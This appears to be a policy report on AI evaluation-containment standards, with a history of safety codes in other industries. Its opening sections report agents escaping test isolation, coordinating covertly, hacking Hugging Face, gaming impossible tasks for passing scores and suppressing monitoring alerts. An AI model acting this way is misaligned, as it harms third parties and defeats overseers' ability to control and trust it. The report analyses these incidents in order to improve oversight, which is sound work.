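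These cases are only part of the total, which depends on what counts as an incident. METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but its list includes agents that only faked results. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company had publicly reported 27 losses of control and told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the larger figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks.

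OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. The company was unaware of the breach for the first 44 to 74 of those days, depending on when in August it discovered it. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the remaining 10 to 40 days. Anthropic acted quickly once it knew about its own breaches, but it began looking only on 23 July, two days after an earlier disclosure by OpenAI. In a congressional letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would have caught the breaches. OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to find breaches that had gone unnoticed for about three months, which is a practical argument for a common reporting rule.

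### Where the testing went wrong

In Anthropic's case, nobody confirmed that the test machines were cut off from the internet. Irregular ran the environment and Anthropic wrote the instructions, so either could have caught the mistake. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests or reading the transcripts more thoroughly might have caught it. The case also complicates the argument for outside testers. They may be more independent than the developer, but their test environment is another system to secure, and the two companies can misunderstand each other about who is securing it.

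OpenAI had isolated its test environment and checked the isolation, but the agents still had access to a shared internal service with previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran this on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

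OpenAI's staff had several warnings. In its technical report, OpenAI gives this sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and saw agents using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it and closed the route they knew about.
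- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The first warning came about six weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the managers leading the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders handled the incident as a security breach, revoking the agents' credentials and reporting the flaw to the software's maker, but the company did not yet understand what the agents' behaviour meant for containing them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

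Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. As Fortune (2026) notes, the company asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators say they disclosed anything important that OpenAI removed. But they didn't examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings in May, or its plans to prevent another attack.

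The tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other task to be discussed there. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents on the board had usually received an impossible task by mistake. They looked for ways to get a passing score instead of stopping.

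A testing standard could require the evaluator to show that each task can be solved. A human expert's solution would be enough, though the hardest problems may not have one. Excluding every task that no model has yet solved would be a mistake, because those tasks keep a test useful as models improve.

### What guidance the developers already had

Containment during a test falls partly under AI evaluation and partly under ordinary computer security, so the table covers both. It includes the main kinds of document a developer could have consulted, but it isn't a complete list.

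| Date | Publisher and document | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | NIST, guide to security testing (SP 800-115) | Advice to agree in writing what testers may and may not attack |
| 2020 | NIST, catalogue of security controls, fifth revision (SP 800-53) | Controls such as blocking network traffic by default, restricting access rights and monitoring systems |
| 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Rules for how a company manages AI |
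| 2024 | Frontier Model Forum, early best practices | General advice on designing and interpreting safety evaluations |
| August 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, sandboxing toolkit | Software for running tests of AI agents in isolation |
| November 2025 | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Guidance on applying software-testing standards to AI |
| January 2026 | NIST AI 800-2, draft | Practices for benchmark tests |
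| July 2026 | International Network, guide to automated evaluation | Practices for third-party evaluators, excluding tests of agents |

Guidance that could have prevented the breaches in Anthropic's tests already existed, but it wasn't binding. Companies have long been advised to block network traffic by default, and they don't need an AI standard to check whether a machine is online. Defining the limits of a security test isn't new either. Anthropic's prompt didn't limit where Claude could look for the hidden text, and the company thinks clear limits would probably have kept the model off the internet. A person hired to attack a client's network would normally have received more precise instructions than Claude did.

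The Hugging Face attack fits more than one category. OpenAI's isolation is the closest example in these cases of good practice that was followed and still failed, because the agents got past it through unknown flaws. But many test runs shared the same credentials for the internal service, against long-standing advice to give each user only the access it needs. Following that advice limits what an intruder can gain by exploiting an unknown flaw, even though a company can't fully defend against such flaws.

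The cooperation between agents was the closest thing to a danger that no standard covered. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. A committee writing in 2024 could have recommended keeping test runs separate, as general security guidance already did, but it would have had little reason to ask evaluators to check whether agents recruited one another. OpenAI had reason to check for this by the end of May 2026, based on its own training runs.

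No rule set a deadline for OpenAI to inform Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the country's parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models already applied, but the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for breaking them.

### Would an earlier standard have prevented the harm?

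The breaches in Anthropic's tests are the strongest case for a standard. If a standard had required evaluators to try to reach the internet from each test machine before starting, and Irregular had followed it, Irregular would very likely have found the open connection. The check takes minutes, and its value doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

A weaker rule, such as requiring evaluators to read a random 10% of transcripts, might have failed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found breaches in six. A random 10% sample would have had only a 47% chance of including any of the six. A requirement to review transcripts would therefore have needed software to search all of them or a method of choosing the suspicious ones.

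The most specific claim about how the Hugging Face breach might have gone differently comes from OpenAI, which says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents got in. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve the monitors it tested in its review, so the review may overstate how well they would have worked, and Wijk and colleagues didn't verify the claim. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after receiving one on 27 June.

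OpenAI has since begun requiring monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An incident on 20 September tested these rules. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's systems detected within minutes that an agent had left its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot, but the training run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. If that is accurate, OpenAI's ability to detect problems had improved far more than its ability to stop a run. A standard that required monitoring but did not test the shutdown would not have exposed this delay.

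Monitoring can also fail when a model interferes with it. In October, OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks and OpenAI paused some for two weeks. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic then introduced new rules for third-party testers and moved 150 product engineers, mainly to security work. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. It has since added a hacking exercise that is deliberately misconfigured and has no permitted solution, to test whether a model stops or looks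 elsewhere for one. The exercise is based on the accident, and other developers could copy it without waiting for a standards committee.

On the normal ISO/IEC schedule of about three years, a formal committee would have had to start in spring 2023 to publish a standard by April 2026. Anthropic ran its first cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, 14 months before the earliest breaches. A committee that started then could have finished in time only by one of the fastest routes. A consortium could also have finished in time, but its members would then have had to adopt the standard and make their contractors follow it.

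The dates show which documents came before the breaches, but not what a developer would have done with a better document, because there was no case in which one developer followed a strict containment standard and comparable developers didn't. Developers could improve future evidence by reporting every serious escape along with the number of tests they had run. Without the number of tests, a company that tests more and looks harder for breaches will seem more dangerous than one that does neither.

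### How institutions responded

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 14 July | Hassabis proposes a standards body |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses the breaches in its tests |
| 3 August | The White House announces its hacking-test framework but doesn't publish it |
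| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| 14–15 September | News of the SAFA talks breaks, and OpenAI confirms them |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the Accord |
| 10 November | Australia accepts its review's recommendations |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hassabis published his proposal the day after the attack ended and two days before Hugging Face disclosed it, so the disclosure can't have prompted the proposal. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. The incidents may have hurried the three companies along later. But by September the companies were also reacting to the stalled executive order and to Amodei's call for slower development, and it's impossible to tell these causes apart from the dates alone.

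Australia's government ordered a rapid review of the Medicare breach and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. OpenAI had reported the breach by emailing a general agency address, and the message took several days to reach the national cyber security centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The review therefore recommended compulsory reporting within a fixed time, and HeadTopics says companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. The government hasn't made clear how long companies will have to report.

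HeadTopics reports that the agent's breach broke no existing Australian law. The review asked the government to consider a new offence for developers whose models cause harm that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Accepting the recommendation commits the government only to considering the offence. If the government creates it, courts will have to decide what steps are reasonable, and a published testing standard would give them a starting point.

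Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that tests should examine the methods an agent uses as well as whether it completes its task. In the Medicare breach, for example, an evaluator who scored only whether the agent had found the health data could have counted the run as a success.

California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled the public about its safety and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the complaint, which describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. The warnings in May and June support that argument. OpenAI can answer that its agents used previously unknown flaws and that nobody had seen agents mount such an attack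 before. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the company responded that California was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

No court has ruled on the allegations. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations in other ways. The state also wants an injunction, which could matter more. Engadget reports that the suit would force OpenAI to monitor its systems and secure its testing environments. If the state wins, OpenAI would have binding rules for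 containing models during tests, while its competitors would still have voluntary ones.

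## Do safety standards in other industries come before or after disasters?

The best-known safety standards for boilers, chemical plants and nuclear power stations came after disasters. Biologists working with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, agreed on rules before any known accident. These four cases can't show how often standards come late, because people remember disasters better than accidents that a standard prevented. They are better evidence of what happens once a standard exists. Chemical companies that joined a voluntary programme without penalties didn't cut their toxic emissions faster than other companies. The nuclear industry's private inspectors, who are backed by a regulator, have a better reputation, although the evidence that they deserve it is less rigorous.

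| Hazard | What prompted action | What followed | Who wrote the rules | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Factory explosion, March 1905 | Massachusetts law, 1907; national code, 1914 edition | A state board; then ASME, the mechanical engineers' society | State law; other governments later adopted the code |
| Chemicals | Gas leak at Bhopal, India, December 1984 | Responsible Care: Canada in 1985, United States in 1989 | Trade associations | Condition of membership; no American expulsions in its first decade |
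| Nuclear power | Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), December 1979 | Electricity companies | Inspections and rankings, backed by insurers and a regulator |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' own warning, July 1974 | Federal guidelines, June 1976 | National Institutes of Health (NIH), after a scientific conference | Conditions on research grants |

### Boilers

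By 1890 Americans were running about 100,000 steam boilers. The typical pressure had risen from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80, and many owners raised it further to get more work from their boilers. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s, ASME's first decade, which is at least one boiler in 500 a year.

No US state had a legal code for boilers when an old backup boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on 10 March 1905. The boiler shot through three floors and the roof, and burning coals set fire to the wreckage. The explosion killed 58 people and injured 117, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. A manager at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler found no sign of carelessness and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover". If he was right, careful operation could not have prevented the explosion,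 and only better rules on building or retiring boilers would have helped.

Manufacturers opposed a Massachusetts boiler law as "needless government interference", according to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). ASME helped to overcome their objections, and the state passed the law in 1907. ASME published the first edition of its own code, a national standard, in 1915. That was ten years after the Brockton explosion and decades after boilers had begun exploding in large numbers.

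Boiler explosions became much rarer during the twentieth century. ASME's boiler code probably contributed, but manufacturers also got better steel and learned to weld it, and there is no comparison group to separate these causes. ASME's histories may also overstate the code's effect, because ASME is describing its own success.

### What Responsible Care asked of chemical companies

The leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In American polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company could do little by itself to improve its reputation. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

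Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and dealings with suppliers, but they didn't set performance levels. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. A company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

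### King and Lenox's test

The most influential study of the programme, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

American plants above a certain size have to report their toxic emissions to the government. King and Lenox used these reports for 246 chemicals and built their measure in three steps:

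1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the smallest accidental spill that a company must report. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.
2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated the emissions to expect from a plant with a given number of employees. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions.
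3. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and tracked how the average changed from year to year.

Comparing plants within the same branch of industry matters because making synthetic fibres is much dirtier than bottling industrial gases. A comparison across branches could make a company look careless merely because it makes fibres.

The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that stayed out. They also polluted more than expected for their size and products. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year. Over six years, that adds up to about a third of the standard deviation across companies.

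King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points among non-members but by only 1.7 points among members. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even if the programme had not caused them.

The evidence that Responsible Care did no measurable good is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this check has little statistical power because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and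 Lenox's models explained only a small part of the variation in how fast companies improved.

King and Lenox blame the absence of sanctions. A dirty company could join, adopt the codes only on paper and cite its membership in its defence after an accident. The association had expelled no members for breaking the codes, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This explanation fits the results, but the study couldn't test it directly because there was no version of Responsible Care with penalties for comparison. King and Lenox based it partly on a contrast with INPO, which differs from Responsible Care in several ways besides sanctions.

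### What later studies found

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered a longer period, used a different method and reached a harsher conclusion. The study followed 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of company that chose to join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline.

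The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% fall. An alternative method, which paired members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, according to *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*.

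The difference may be because an explosion costs a company far more than routine pollution does. An explosion can destroy the plant, stop production and lead to lawsuits, so managers have their own reasons to follow good advice on preventing one. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, and a company saves money by doing less to control them. If this is right, a voluntary code works better when members mainly need to know what to do than when they don't want to pay for the safety measures.

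Peer pressure may also have worked better at reducing accidents than pollution. The national commission on the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill cites an analysis that attributes Responsible Care's success to executives pressing their counterparts at other companies to comply. That claim is hard to reconcile with King and Lenox's results on pollution, but the accident results don't rule it out.

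King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry responded to the criticism, after some resistance, by changing the programme's leadership, introducing outside checks and designing a system for disciplining companies that didn't comply. Certification by an outside auditor became compulsory in 2005. King thought the early signs were good, because members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

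Two later studies compared plants before and after certification became compulsory and found no such improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both could have missed a small effect, but outside auditing was not a complete remedy. Auditing and certifying how a company manages its plants doesn't by itself require lower emissions or impose a penalty.

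Responsible Care seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, and less once the programme existed. Companies could therefore gain from the programme even if their plants became no cleaner. King and Lenox had made the related point that a trade association can try to change how the public sees pollution instead of reducing it.

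### Why INPO has a better reputation

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted stricter government rules, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the accident, partly because they hoped to avoid tougher regulation.

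Federal safety rules already covered reactors before the accident. But according to Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the industry didn't understand how much more supervision a reactor needs than a coal-fired power station. The title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who said that each company licensed to run a reactor was a hostage of every other. Another serious accident anywhere in the country could have threatened them all.

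By 2011 INPO was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 companies, every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Much of its influence comes from embarrassment. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how INPO privately shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst at an annual meeting. The head of a badly run plant may be able to brush off an inspector, but it is harder to brush off a chief executive who has just seen the plant ranked near the bottom in front of his peers.

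Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a study for a federal commission on nuclear policy, summarises Rees's other findings. INPO's board members come from the industry but rarely overrule its staff. Its inspectors examine senior management as well as the plant, and it raises its standards over time. If a plant's managers resist, INPO takes the matter to their superiors. Rees describes in detail how it had the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania replaced.

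Insurance adds financial pressure. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident at any one plant, so each has a stake in how the others operate. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership less voluntary than it looks. But insurers may have been slow to threaten weak members with loss of coverage, because in 1992 the National Research Council was still recommending that chronic poor performers face cancellation of their insurance.

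INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO doesn't have to do this often for it to matter, because a company that ignores INPO knows the NRC might close its plant.

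### How strong is the evidence for INPO?

Nuclear workers' safety has improved greatly since Three Mile Island. According to Stoneturn Consultants, the average dose among workers who received any measurable radiation had fallen by more than 90% by 2008, and serious injuries and illnesses were four to five times less common at nuclear plants than at fossil-fuel plants. But these figures don't measure the chance of another meltdown. In 2002 inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten deep into the reactor's lid. INPO's inspections had not prevented this near disaster, and later reviews concluded that the NRC and the plant could have prevented it by following established procedures.

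Researchers also can't easily tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operator belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits any safety culture in the industry to tougher enforcement and to the protest movements, whose members learned to find faults in individual plants. The two favourable accounts, by Rees and Stoneturn Consultants, are not independent, because Stoneturn relied mainly on Rees for INPO's first 15 years.

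Secrecy is the most common objection to INPO. INPO keeps its plant assessments confidential, arguing that staff speak more freely to inspectors when nobody else will read the report. Campaigners led by Ralph Nader sued for access and lost in 1993 after nine years of litigation. In 1985, the industry's own advisers had recommended that INPO name the best plants and those needing special attention, but the companies rejected this recommendation, the only one they turned down. Rees could write his book largely because one operator, the Tennessee Valley Authority, is federally owned and had to release its INPO papers under freedom-of-information law.

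The argument about candour is plausible, and the NRC can read the assessments even though the public can't. But secrecy also prevents the kind of study that embarrassed the chemical industry. King and Lenox could check Responsible Care because the government published each plant's emissions. Outside researchers can't use INPO's grades to check whether plants with poor scores improve, or whether INPO treats large members more gently. They have therefore had less chance to test INPO than Responsible Care, even though INPO has the better reputation.

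### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments. They worried, among other things, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Researchers followed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the risk. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

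The guidelines required stricter laboratories for more dangerous experiments and banned a few outright. They were mandatory for researchers who received NIH money and voluntary for private companies. From the start, NIH could penalize a university that broke the rules by withdrawing its grants. The scientists also had less to fight over than most standards committees, since the commercial industry barely existed. Genentech, one of the first companies to build its business on the technique, was founded only in 1976.

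No known epidemic or serious outbreak has come from this research. The guidelines may have prevented one, or the danger may have been small. NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. The case shows that experts can write and enforce a standard before an accident happens.

### Why a list of disasters is misleading

Famous disasters usually happened without a good standard in place, partly because good standards make disasters less likely. Suppose that 100 new technologies are equally dangerous, and that half of them get a standard early. If disasters strike 60% of the technologies without an early standard and 10% of those with one, there will be 30 disasters in the first group and five in the second. A historian who studied only these 35 disasters would conclude that standards came late 86% of the time, although they came late for only 50% of the technologies.

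The invented example assumes that early standards work well. If they made no difference, the historian would get the right answer. The size of the bias therefore depends on how well the standards worked, which the historian can't learn by studying only disasters.

Looking only at industry codes introduces a different bias. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes in American trade associations, found them only in industries that the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy. An industry usually gets that reputation because something has gone wrong, so its code tends to come afterward. Such a sample leaves out rules that companies adopted quietly before the public was angry.

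Disasters that led to no new standard are also easy to overlook. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, Britain required operators to show how they would manage the hazards of each installation. The American oil industry's trade association resisted a similar requirement for years. The American government did not announce one until September 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, according to the commission that investigated the blowout. If a historian paired that rule with the 2010 blowout, it would look like a response within months, even though it came more than two decades after Piper Alpha.

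The starting date matters for the other cases too. ASME's code came ten years after the Brockton explosion, but a historian could reasonably count from the first deadly boiler explosions of the nineteenth century. A fairer study would begin with hazards that experts had identified by a given date, before anyone knew which would end in disaster, and record when each got a standard and when, if ever, it caused serious harm. It would also need to estimate how dangerous each hazard was, so that harmless technologies with early rules didn't count as successes.

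### How frontier AI compares

| Feature | Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 | 26 in 2011, running every American power reactor | Three planning SAFA; six signed the Accord |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Strong after Three Mile Island | Partial |
| Regulator in reserve | Pollution laws, but nobody enforced the codes | The NRC could close a plant | No American agency has the job of enforcing SAFA's findings |
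| Agreed test | Published emissions, but no target | Regular inspections by experienced staff | None |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in its small number of companies. Their chief executives can meet in one room, and each would notice if another broke a promise. But SAFA isn't expected to include every frontier developer at first, whereas INPO covers every American reactor operator. Competition is also stronger in AI. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, so they had less to lose by helping one another. An AI developer that teaches a competitor how to fix a safety problem may lose customers to that competitor.

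AI developers only partly share a reputation. Barnett and King argue that companies suffer for one another's mistakes when outsiders can't tell them apart, as with most chemical producers. Customers can easily tell OpenAI from Anthropic, so after an accident at one they may move to the other. Legislators are less likely to distinguish between them. Australia's planned rules, which followed a breach by OpenAI's agent, would also cover other frontier developers.

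The largest difference between AI and nuclear power is that nuclear power has a regulator to back up its private standards body. The American government can stop an AI developer, as its export-control order against Anthropic showed, but no agency has the ongoing job of reading a private body's findings and acting on them. In this respect, SAFA as planned would be closer to Responsible Care, whose members had little to fear from the association.

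Frontier AI's greatest weakness here is the lack of an agreed test. An inspector can test a boiler by filling it with water, raising the pressure above its working level and looking for leaks, and another inspector should get the same result. AI evaluators can still disagree about what to count, as METR's three estimates for a single model show. INPO's experience suggests that a single number isn't essential, because its rankings rely heavily on the judgement of people who have run reactors. That works only while the companies at the bottom accept the inspectors' judgement, and an AI developer ranked last could plausibly argue that a different method would have put it first.

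## Which designs reduce delay or capture, and what do they cost?

Reducing delay can conflict with preventing capture, because committees are usually sped up by removing people and protected from capture by adding them. The conflict is smaller when a small group drafts the standard and a separate, balanced body votes on it. A public authority can step in if they miss the deadline. Each of these arrangements exists somewhere, but nobody has combined them for frontier AI. Such a system would also need a public institute able to check the results. The American institute is short of money, and neither it nor its British counterpart can legally demand access to a model.

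### Writing the draft before the committee meets

NIST started a pilot project in March 2025 to write "zero drafts", full proposals that a standards body can take up instead of starting from scratch. NIST chooses a topic after consulting the public, publishes an outline and then a draft, and revises the draft as comments arrive. It then submits the result to a standards body, so the broad consultation happens before the formal process begins. Comments are public record, so outsiders can see who asked for what, which they can't do at JTC 21.

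NIST published its draft on documenting models and datasets, one of the pilot's two topics, in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September, 18 months after the project began. The whole process would take 27 months if a standards body then used ISO/IEC's shortest route of nine months, or 54 months if the committee reopened every question and used the normal 36. NIST expects committees to make changes. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by project leader Dunietz, presents faster and broader work as something the pilot has yet to prove.

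The second topic, testing, was still at the outline stage when NIST updated its project page on 30 July 2026. The planned text is a general framework in which each organisation defines its own requirements, and it won't focus on specific methods. Even if the project succeeded quickly, someone else would still have to set the tasks and threshold for a hacking test.

A first draft also determines much of what people later argue about. Having a public agency write it is safer than having a company submit its internal policy, but large companies have the most staff to write comments. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the process as a route to voluntary standards "grounded in industry expertise" (Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*).

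### Publishing early and revising often

A standards body can also publish a provisional standard and replace it on a fixed schedule, such as the quarterly updates Hassabis proposed. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in a quarter and 512 in 36 months, so tests updated quarterly would stay much closer to what models can do. The rules on logging and the number of attempts could go in a separate document that is revised less often, so that the committee doesn't reopen them every quarter.

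Frequent revision makes results harder to compare, since a model may fail the spring version of a test and pass the summer version only because the test became easier. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running both versions on the same models. Each revision also gives companies another chance to lobby for a more lenient threshold. An automatic expiry date would prevent false reassurance from an outdated pass mark, but a developer that preferred no test could try to delay the replacement until the old version expired.

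### Small groups and balanced votes

Small drafting groups save time because fewer people have to agree on each sentence, but they can leave out whole interests. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample of 143 JTC 21 members, 13 came from civil society. A group of five drawn at random from that sample would have a 62% chance of including none of them, compared with 13% for a group of 20. Reserving a seat for civil society would solve this with less delay than enlarging the group. The European decision of October 2025 to use small groups was riskier because it came with permission to skip the final vote, which removed a check on the drafters' work.

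Voting limits protect the later decision. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies in the United States, traditionally considers a safety committee balanced if no single interest holds more than a third of the seats. If a text needs two-thirds of the votes, a group with exactly a third can't pass or block it alone. The limit has to apply to the final vote too, or companies can pack the meeting with their own voters, as the steel producers did.

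Applying such a limit to JTC 21's experts would be costly. Corporations and consultancies supplied 78 of the 143 people in the sample. If they counted as one interest, the committee would need 91 more people from other groups to reduce their share to a third. At the earlier invented figure of €90,000 a year for a full-time expert, that would cost about €8.2 million a year, nearly twice what the four EU-funded organisations receive on average for all their standards work. The committee could instead remove 46 industry members, but it would lose their knowledge. Weighting votes would cost almost nothing, but companies would still write most of the text.

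Paying for outsiders' seats helps only if they can do the work. A union representative who attends four meetings a year can't match a company engineer who drafts every week. The source of the money matters too, because a consumer group paid by SAFA would depend on the companies it was supposed to restrain. Simcoe found that IETF drafts with university or non-profit authors took three to six months longer, which gives a rough idea of the delay from adding outsiders. That delay is substantial for a test meant to last a quarter but modest for a three-year standard on how to run tests.

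### Disclosure and published dissent

Publishing participants' employers and consultants' clients costs little and makes voting limits enforceable, since nobody can cap an interest group's votes without knowing who belongs to it. Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards body, lists delegates in its meeting reports. But disclosure doesn't remove conflicts of interest, so it is a poor substitute for balanced votes. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports experiments in which advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose a conflict, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough.

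Published dissent lets outsiders see what a committee's compromise leaves out. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, published his own appendix to its report. He wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

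A dissent about a hacking test could record that two members thought the threshold was ten times too high. But a developer could file a dissent to discredit a test it had failed, and a court might give less weight to a standard whose drafters disagreed. Requiring dissenters to name their employers and propose an alternative threshold would make empty objections easier to recognise.

### When the state writes the rule

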